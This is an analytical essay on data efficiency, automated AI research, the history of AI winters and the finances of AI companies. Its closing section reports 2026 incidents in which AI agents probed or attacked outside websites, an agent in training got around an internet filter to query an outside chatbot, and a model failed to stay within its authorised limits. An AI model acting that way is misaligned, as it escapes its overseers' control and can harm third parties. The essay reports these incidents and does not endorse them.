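Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that inefficient training could still automate a lot of office work. Most of an accountant's or analyst's tasks are common, so developers can collect examples of them and spread the cost across all customers.

Whether buying demonstrations pays off depends on how much work the model does. The model in the earlier example needs $400 million of demonstrations for one occupation, at $400 for each day's work. If it does the work of a million people for 250 days a year, the data cost $1.60 per person per working day in the first year. If only 1,000 people do that job, the data cost $1,600 per person per day, four times their wages. Ignoring the cost of running the model, the data would pay for themselves within a year if it replaced the work of about 4,000 people.

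The argument is therefore weakest for rare tasks. One company's unwritten refund rule is useful only to that company and may change next month. Patel thinks people in many jobs, including software engineering, face problems every day that are far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes their work more valuable. Saved notes and in-context learning can let models handle some unfamiliar tasks, but nobody knows how many.

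Copying is another weakness. Patel cites an Epoch AI finding that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He attributes this to data, since competitors can train on a model's answers, while its design and training tricks are harder to extract. If he is right, a company that pays $400 million for demonstrations may have only a few months before rivals sell the same skill for less. Users would still benefit, but the company might not recover the cost.

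Patel (2025) also sees a contradiction in the strategy. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that if a system that learns like a person is close, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed". There would be little point in paying to teach individual skills that a new model could soon learn on the job. But a company that doesn't know when such a system will arrive can reasonably earn money from this training in the meantime. Some of the skills, especially programming, might also help it develop that system.

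### Forethought's case that AI will find the method

Patel says AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that he now believes AI systems will take over AI research from end to end, which he called "a reluctant view" because the implications are so large. He put the chance that AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%.

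Discovery Loop is built around this plan. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and three former colleagues founded it in August 2026 to automate the cycle of proposing, running and learning from experiments. UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion* reports the company's claim that its agents have completed over 5,000 cycles of improving its models and infrastructure. Inc. Russia lists LeCun among the investors and notes that there is still no evidence that any system can develop stronger models entirely by itself.

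Forethought's September 2026 essay gives the most detailed argument that data won't stop this process. It describes a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of chips stays roughly constant. Forethought places the start at the point where a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Together they might then supply ten times as much research labour as the humans alone. In the essay's rough calculation, labour accounts for half of what drives software research, so software progress would be about three times as fast (√10). Overall AI progress would be about twice as fast, because compute growth wouldn't speed up.

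Forethought first argues that a learning method discovered inside a data centre, on programming and mathematics, could also work on messy real-world tasks. A critic might doubt this because trained networks transfer badly, but learning methods can transfer better than the networks they produce. A network trained on chess can't play Go, for example, while the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. The transformer, which researchers designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved in people who hunted for food, and it also works for string theory. AI companies could test for transfer directly, for example by developing a method on programming problems and then trying it on accounting software and video games.

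These examples are persuasive, and the DeepMind rule that learned from Atari games adds another. But the list is selective, because people forget the algorithms that didn't spread. Even a method that transfers still needs something to learn from. Forethought accepts this, but guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion.

Companies might refuse to supply the data even if everyone would gain from sharing it. Forethought illustrates this with three firms in the sandwich industry that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, and the third firm can demand $4 of that because its data are now scarce. So each firm would rather be the only holdout than take an equal $3 share.

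The second argument is that progress will slow once the data are as good as the best experts' work, because AI systems would then have to create better examples themselves. They might work on a problem for a long time, then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. Forethought notes that data in many fields are already close to the best human standard. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

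The third argument is that AI systems doing research might be worse at using their own inventions than at using human ones, a problem Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Models understand transformers well because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When an AI system invents a replacement, none of that writing will exist, and a model with poor sample efficiency could not learn the new technique from a few papers the way a person could. Developers could address this by generating many examples of each new technique, which would take compute, or by improving how models learn.

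### Would progress still accelerate?

Forethought concludes that these obstacles would slow each stage of progress by a similar proportion without stopping the acceleration. In its example without the obstacles, AI takes four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the obstacles, these stages take six months and six weeks, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first. Forethought would be surprised if the obstacles more than doubled the total time.

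In a simple model, Forethought's step is valid for any handicap that stays the same. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. If AI systems do all the research, and work twice as fast whenever their software becomes twice as efficient, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r at 1.5, that is 79% as long, so progress accelerates. If every piece of research takes 50% longer, so does every doubling, but each still takes 79% as long as the one before.

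It fails if the handicap keeps growing. With r at 1.5, progress would stop accelerating if each doubling of efficiency made further research another 26% slower. This could happen if AI systems' work became steadily harder to check, or if each new technique relied on several earlier ones that humans had also never written about. The handicap could also shrink, and Forethought expects the paradigm tax to disappear once models learn efficiently enough.

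Forethought's caveat about compute is more serious. Some algorithms, like the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, so algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. Forethought says this would also halve r. In the simple model, halving r from 1.5 to 0.75 makes each doubling take 26% longer than the last, and any r below 2 would fall below 1 when halved. Forethought acknowledges that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion", but sets it aside because the shortage is of compute, not data.

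That is a reasonable limit for an essay about data, but whether AI can overcome its own inefficiency depends on both. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from past trends that feedback loops from automating AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Those trends come from years when training compute was growing quickly, so they may overstate what automated researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of compute.

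The process might also never start. Forethought thinks data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research itself. Models can learn from plenty of code, but there is much less data on research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argued that as a field advances, researchers have to keep updating their taste from only a few results, so acceleration might require human-level sample efficiency from the beginning. Forethought replied to a similar objection that AI systems could make up for poor judgment by testing constantly and thinking much more, which would be slow but might be good enough given their other advantages.

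### What AI contributes to research now

Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the exact share is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, which may be why METR found a larger acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic's revised share prospectus, which has to disclose risks, warns that the company may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193*.

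Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. These results fit Forethought's worry about taste, though two projects are too few to estimate a success rate and stronger models have come out since.

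In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops from AI to AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. This is compatible with the acceleration at Anthropic, because AI can speed up research while companies keep adding chips and people, even if progress would slow again once the companies stopped adding them.

None of this evidence shows whether AI systems can make learning more sample-efficient. Much of the work they speed up is programming, and better programs often save compute without saving data. The NanoGPT Slowrun contest, where every entry trains on the same text, could provide a direct test. Researchers could give AI agents and human teams the same starting recipe and compute, then compare how far each lowers the loss. They would also have to check that the winning methods still work on much larger datasets.

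## What caused earlier AI winters, and could another follow?

Governments and companies have cut AI funding sharply before. Most accounts describe one winter from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in 1987 and lasted into the 1990s. Technical limits contributed to both, but politics, cheaper competitors and broken promises were also major causes. At least one historian doubts that the first winter happened.

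### Why the US stopped paying for machine translation

The first big funding cut was in machine translation. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated selected Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. The US military, the CIA and the National Science Foundation supported research for about a decade, then set up a committee called ALPAC to examine the results. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found that there was no useful machine translation of general scientific text and that none was likely soon.

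Hutchins (1996) explains in *ALPAC* that the committee's argument was mostly about cost. When the Georgetown team tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, which took slightly longer and cost more than translating the text by hand. Uncorrected output was cheap to produce, but the committee assumed that people took twice as long to read it as a good human translation. The machine could be cheaper for a document with only a few readers, but with more than 20, the readers' lost time cost more than a human translator.

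Human translators were also easy to find. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee concluded that there was "no emergency in the field of translation".

The ALPAC committee put total spending on machine translation research at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer, because the committee's figure included foreign research, unrelated linguistics and probably a lot of computer equipment.

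The poor translations reflected a technical limit. Many words have several meanings, and a program can't choose between them without some information about the subject of the text. But even a much better program would have had to compete with cheap and plentiful human translators.

The report ended most US government funding for about twenty years, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. Projects at Harvard and two other universities had stopped before it came out, Georgetown had received no money since 1963, and the University of Texas carried on until 1975. Nelson (1967), reporting for Science, found that few American institutions still had translation projects.

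ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, wanted the government to keep funding research on language and computers, and to do it on a fairly large scale. He warned that work with miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive".

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from several researchers. Lighthill spent two months on the survey and described it as a lay person's view.

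Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mainly of building robots. He found respectable progress in automation and brain models, though less than researchers had hoped. He thought the work on robots had gone so badly that he doubted AI was a single field.

Lighthill gave one general cause for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. Many early programs solved problems by searching through sequences of actions. With b possible actions at each step, there are b^d possible sequences of d steps. Ten actions and 20 steps give 10²⁰ sequences. Each additional step makes the search ten times as long, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. Lighthill said this growth had rapidly cancelled out the advantages of more powerful computers in automatic theorem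 proving.

This was a more severe efficiency limit than the one developers face today. With Hoffmann's constants, a thousand times more training compute cuts a language model's reducible loss by about 65%, while in the search problem the same increase allows a plan only 15% longer.

Lighthill saw that programs could avoid much of the search if their designers gave them detailed human knowledge about the problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He considered this a setback for AI, because researchers had hoped to find general methods, and DENDRAL's knowledge was useful only in one branch of chemistry.

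The AI pioneer John McCarthy replied in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. That was fair, but recognising the problem did not solve it. McCarthy also noted that Lighthill named many authors he had consulted but no specific papers.

The historian Thomas Haigh gives a more political explanation in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. He says the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. In his introduction, Lighthill says only that the council wanted a general view because it was receiving more applications. The report badly damaged confidence in British AI research for almost a decade. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme,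 which was partly a response to a Japanese project.

In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025) connects Lighthill's report with the current argument over whether AI is a technological leap or a financial bubble. The comparison suits the technical doubts better than the financial ones, because Lighthill was advising a public research council and British AI had hardly any customers.

### Did the first winter happen?

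American AI researchers also depended on public money. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), most federal support came from the military, especially the research agency ARPA, later renamed DARPA. In the 1960s, ARPA gave large sums to a few well-connected laboratories without competitive review or specific deliverables.

In 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military spending on basic research, and Haigh describes a 1973 law that stopped ARPA from funding anything not directly related to military needs. Both laws came from Vietnam War-era concern about military influence over universities. They would have reduced ARPA's support for open-ended AI research even if the research had been going well.

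Researchers had also promised too much. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, recalled that his colleagues' first proposals to DARPA were too optimistic, and that they then felt unable to promise less in the next one. For example, DARPA wanted a speech-recognition system that could respond to a pilot's commands, but the one it got recognized only words spoken in a particular order. In 1974 DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

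Even that cancellation has more than one explanation. Ron Ohlander, a DARPA official, said ten years later that the agency had sacrificed the speech project to make room for newer ideas, and that most of its AI programme had survived. He wasn't there at the time and was repeating what colleagues had told him.

Haigh argues that AI as a whole kept growing. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, while growth in its parent society was levelling off. These figures show that a few prominent laboratories could lose funding while interest in the field grew. They don't show that research money was plentiful, because membership costs much less than a laboratory.

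### The cost of expert systems

In the 1980s, companies took up expert systems, the approach Lighthill had found disappointing. An expert system solves problems in a narrow field using rules taken from human specialists, such as "if the order includes this disk drive, add that cable". The best-known, XCON, configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985, companies were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI, mostly on their own AI departments.

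Governments also spent heavily. Japan set aside $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build machines that could hold conversations and reason like people. DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which had spent $100 million by 1985. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls the result a government-funded bubble and considers the collapse that followed to be the only real AI winter.

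Expert systems avoided long searches, but someone had to collect the knowledge they used. An engineer interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, tried the rules on real cases, and went back to the specialist when they failed. People often can't explain how they make a decision, so this could take many rounds. If an engineer and a specialist produced five reliable rules a day, a system with 10,000 rules would take them eight years, and they would have to revise it whenever the business changed.

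Rules can also conflict. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs of rules that might contradict each other, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Engineers didn't check every pair, but large systems were still hard to change safely. They could also make absurd mistakes on unusual cases and couldn't learn from them. By the early 1990s, even XCON had become too expensive to maintain.

This was another efficiency limit, but the scarce resource was expert labour instead of computation. It clearly resembles Patel's complaint that developers now hire hundreds of experts for each skill they add to a language model. But a language model can often apply what it learned from demonstrations to new cases, whereas an expert system could handle only the cases its rules covered.

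### What the 1984 panel said

At their national conference in 1984, while the boom was still growing, AI researchers held a panel on the danger of a collapse. The panel is often said to have predicted that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, lead to a severe cut in funding and end serious research, but its published record, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), contains no such prediction. Marvin Minsky is sometimes credited with the warning, but he wasn't on the panel.

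Drew McDermott of Yale warned of a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would fail because its autonomous vehicles didn't work, the Japanese project would go nowhere, every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would then rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people called this an "AI Winter", but he didn't think it or even a milder version was likely.

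His worst case was more accurate than he expected. DARPA cut its AI spending deeply after a new official, Jack Schwartz, took charge of the computing office in 1987. Japan's project ended in 1992 without meeting its original goals, most of the specialist companies failed, and many researchers renamed their work. The scenario was too bleak in some respects, because a few DARPA projects survived and one, a planning system, saved the military a great deal of money in the 1991 Gulf War.

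Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought the press hardly mattered. He worried about large companies whose new AI groups had little training in the subject. When those groups disappointed their employers, he expected the companies' presidents to complain to senior defence officials, who would then stop funding research.

John McDermott, who had built XCON's first version, doubted that disappointed customers would leave. He thought people who expected too much would become better informed, as long as some systems were useful. When someone in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems besides his own, he named several but admitted he didn't know how much money most of them were saving.

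B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University asked, "Has AI paid its way?" and answered yes, mainly because of what it had taught people about the mind. He also criticised the belief that "all it takes is more of the same", meaning more rules and faster computers. Critics of scaling now make a similar argument, although Chandrasekaran was talking about systems that could not learn.

Ohlander correctly expected some hardware and expert-system companies to fail, but he wrongly thought government funding would continue and probably increase. By his account, every branch of the armed forces was starting or expanding an AI programme at the time, so the mistake was easy to make.

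### The Lisp-machine collapse

The first companies to fail sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp. Most American AI researchers programmed in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary machines, so firms such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. built computers specifically for it. This market collapsed in 1987. General-purpose workstations from companies like Sun Microsystems had become fast enough to run Lisp well, and they cost much less. An industry worth about half a billion dollars largely disappeared within a year.

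This happened because Lisp had become cheaper to run, not because of any limit on AI. The change helped researchers but badly hurt companies that had borrowed or raised money to sell them special machines. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on AI companies of the 1980s, covers both the hardware makers and the software firms that grew up around them. Its title reflects a common complaint that people stop calling a technology AI once it is useful, which makes the field's record look worse than it is.

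| Episode | Technical limit | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | Programs could not use context to find the right meaning | Human translators were cheap and plentiful |
| British AI, 1973 | Combinatorial explosion | Dispute over the Edinburgh laboratory |
| US laboratories, 1970s | Search was slow and speech systems were rigid | New limits on military funding; inflated promises |
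| Lisp machines, 1987 | None | Ordinary computers became good enough |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | Collecting and updating knowledge cost too much | Inflated promises; a new DARPA official with other priorities |

### From a technical limit to a funding cut

A technical limit can lead to an AI winter if it makes progress harder than researchers expected and they fail to deliver what they promised. Customers and sponsors then lose confidence and cut funding, which slows research further and makes the next promise harder to keep.

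A limit disappoints people only if they expected more, so promises matter. *Broken Promises* (Garvy, 2018) treats them as central to AI's first two cycles of boom and bust, between 1956 and 1996. The combinatorial explosion affected every computer scientist working on search, but it was most damaging to those who had promised human-level intelligence within a decade or two.

Each step in this chain can also fail to lead to the next. John McDermott argued that a missed promise may do little harm if the product is still useful. One sponsor's loss of confidence may not matter if there are others. Haigh says early AI was vulnerable because it depended on a few laboratories, a few sponsors and very expensive computers, and had almost nothing to sell. AI companies now have plenty to sell, but they still rely on a few investors and very expensive computers.

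### Is there a technical limit now?

Training data and compute are becoming scarcer relative to demand, but the best models were still improving quickly in late 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in an interview that AI progress could stall, though he thinks this is unlikely.

Sponsors usually discover late that a method has reached its limit. After one disappointing model, nobody can tell whether the method has reached its limit or the developer made a mistake. Many people drew too strong a conclusion from GPT-4.5, for example. Convincing evidence of a limit would probably require disappointing models from several companies in a row, while they were trying different methods.

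### Have companies kept their promises?

AI companies have made some promises that are easy to check. For example, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it misses that date, the failure will be as visible as that of DARPA's autonomous vehicles.

Customers care most about the promise that AI will make them money, and the evidence on this is mixed. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. The AI100 panel judged that AI is "not yet paying its way", which is harsher than Chandrasekaran's answer in 1984, although the panel was talking about money.

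An AI tool can help a company without noticeably changing its overall profit. If the tool saves 1% of staff time, for example, the company may just get a little more work done. But companies could also be buying tools that don't help much. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. So much of the extra activity may not have produced anything users wanted.

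These figures don't yet show that AI has failed to deliver what was promised. In the 1980s, companies also took years to find out whether their expert systems were worth maintaining.

### How much money do AI companies make?

Revenue is much better evidence of confidence than surveys, because it shows that customers are willing to spend money. AI companies usually publicise a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that earned $5 billion last month has a run rate of $60 billion, even if it earned only $30 billion over the past twelve months.

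| Company | Reported run rate | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | over $20 billion | Its chief financial officer |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | near $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | over $65 billion | One unnamed source |

Sherwood News reported the 2025 figure, which the finance chief gave publicly. The Business Times reported the August figure for OpenAI, and Axios reported the September one. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the September figure. An increase from $40 billion to $70 billion in under seven weeks would be very surprising, so the two reports may have used different definitions or described different months. Reuters reported the Anthropic figure.

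Even the lowest 2026 figure is twice OpenAI's 2025 figure, so customers were clearly spending much more. But a run rate doesn't include costs, and a company could double its revenue by selling answers for less than they cost to produce. Audited accounts, which companies have to publish once they sell shares to the public, will be a much better test.

Nvidia reported $96.2 billion of revenue for the quarter ending in July 2026, about $89 billion of it from data centres, which shows strong demand for chips. But the buyers are AI companies and cloud providers, and their spending is evidence that they expect future returns, not that they are already earning them. Strong hardware sales can also come shortly before a collapse, as they did for makers of Lisp machines.

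### What the valuations assume

OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed in September 2026. Its valuation in March was $852 billion.

At a $1.4 trillion valuation, investors would be paying 20 times OpenAI's highest reported revenue run rate of $70 billion. If revenue stayed at that level and OpenAI kept a fifth of it as profit, it would earn $14 billion a year, and investors would need a hundred years to get their money back. For the valuation to be 25 times annual profit, which is still high for a mature company, OpenAI would need about $280 billion of revenue at the same margin, or four times the highest reported run rate.

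A fourfold increase isn't absurd for a company whose revenue has more than tripled in a year, but it means the current price already includes several more years of rapid growth. If growth slowed to an ordinary rate, investors could lose most of their money even if the company remained healthy.

### Who would stop paying?

OpenAI raised much of its money from very few investors. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing, so some of their investment comes back to them as revenue. This can work well while demand grows, but if demand falls, both companies lose on their OpenAI shares and their sales at the same time.

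Borrowing adds a different risk, because borrowers have to repay their debts on schedule however slowly AI improves. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, while building data centres for OpenAI. A month later, Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital agreed to develop a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana through a joint venture, financed partly with debt.

Debt also magnifies losses. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $8 billion of borrowed money and the data centre's value falls by 30%, the owner loses its entire $2 billion and the lenders are short by $1 billion. Without debt, the owner would have lost $3 billion but still had a data centre worth $7 billion.

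The four large technology companies that plan to spend $725 billion in 2026 are in a stronger position than most AI start-ups, because they already make large profits from advertising, online shopping and older cloud services. They could afford to write off a bad year of AI investment. But they could also stop quickly, since no law or treaty obliges them to keep building, whereas DARPA's mission required some research whatever the market was doing.

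### Would AI companies survive a stall?

The best argument against another full winter is that many people already find AI products useful. If no model improved again, programmers would still use the current ones, and companies would spend years learning to apply them. In 1973, by contrast, sponsors who stopped believing in future progress had almost no other reason to fund AI.

A company could also become more profitable by doing less research. As a hypothetical example, suppose it has revenue of $70 billion a year and spends $35 billion serving customers and $60 billion on training and new capacity. It would lose $25 billion a year. If it cut the $60 billion to $20 billion, it would make a profit of $15 billion and could survive after investors stopped funding growth.

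That argument assumes prices hold up. If the leading models stopped improving, open models, now about four months behind, would soon match them, and customers would have little reason to pay much more than the cost of running a model. If competition halved the imaginary company's prices without bringing in new customers, its revenue would barely cover the cost of serving its existing ones. The Lisp-machine makers had the same problem when cheap workstations caught up with their machines.

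AI products would almost certainly survive a slowdown, but the companies selling them might not, and current spending on new models certainly depends on continued gains. A stall would benefit customers who want cheap access to today's abilities, but hurt banks that had lent money for data centres on the assumption that demand would rise.

### Four possible outcomes

"Another AI winter" could describe several quite different futures.

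| Outcome | What the money would do | What would happen to research | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress without a crash | Revenue and investment keep growing, but less quickly | Each new generation improves less | Several developers disappoint on private tests; longer gaps between large gains |
| Market crash without a research winter | Valuations fall, lenders lose money and weaker firms close | Laboratories keep improving models with existing chips | Failed refinancing and idle data centres, while capability measures still rise |
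| Full winter | Private and public funding both fall for years | Laboratories shrink and researchers leave | Companies cancel training runs for lack of money; government grants and hiring fall |
| Slowdown for safety | Demand and funding can stay high | Developers delay training or releases they could afford | Announced pauses, new laws, or working models kept from the public |

AI progress could quite plausibly slow without a crash if data and compute become expensive gradually, because companies would have time to adjust their plans and customers would still be adopting earlier models. Falling revenue growth alone would be poor evidence that progress had slowed, since even a successful market eventually has fewer new customers to win. Private tests, which developers can't train for, would measure progress better than familiar benchmarks.

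A market can crash even when the technology hasn't failed. This happened on a small scale with Lisp machines, whose makers failed just as Lisp became cheaper to use. A crash in AI could even help some researchers by leaving a large supply of cheap processors. But training frontier models costs so much that a severe crash would probably slow their development for a while, and a long shortage of money could turn that slowdown into a full winter.

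Few people have put a probability on any of these. In his 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post on William Eden's prediction, Erich Grunewald gave a 5% chance of an AI winter by 2030, which he defined as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. The estimate is old, and he didn't claim it was robust. His definition is also loose. If the four companies halved their planned $725 billion, they would still spend about $360 billion, not far below the $410 billion they spent in 2025. That would be a disaster for chip makers, but it would pay for far more AI research than the field had a few years ago. A better definition would also require funding to stay low for several years.

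### The pauses of 2026

The fourth outcome has already happened briefly. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

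Anthropic announced its own restrictions at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

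Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Meta said it had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

These pauses are almost the opposite of an AI winter. DARPA cancelled its speech project because the system could do too little, while OpenAI stopped training partly because its agents could do things it had not allowed. A chart of public models would show no progress in either case. An outsider would need to know whether the developer had run out of money or ideas, or had a better model that it was unwilling to release.

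A company could use safety as an excuse for not releasing a disappointing model, and independent evaluations would help reveal this. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to do so, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment. If such evaluators confirmed that an unreleased model was much more capable than the public ones, a lack of new releases would be weak evidence that scaling had reached its limits.

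It is less clear that governments will impose a longer slowdown. In late September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the safety agreement he signed with six technology companies was voluntary. A serious accident could quickly make governments more willing to impose one.

A pause for safety could still end in a market crash. A day after news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking another $30 billion, so a short delay evidently hadn't stopped it from asking for a higher valuation. A pause of a year or two would be harder to finance. Data-centre owners would still owe interest, rivals could catch up, and investors would have to decide whether they were waiting for a safer model or for growth that might never come.
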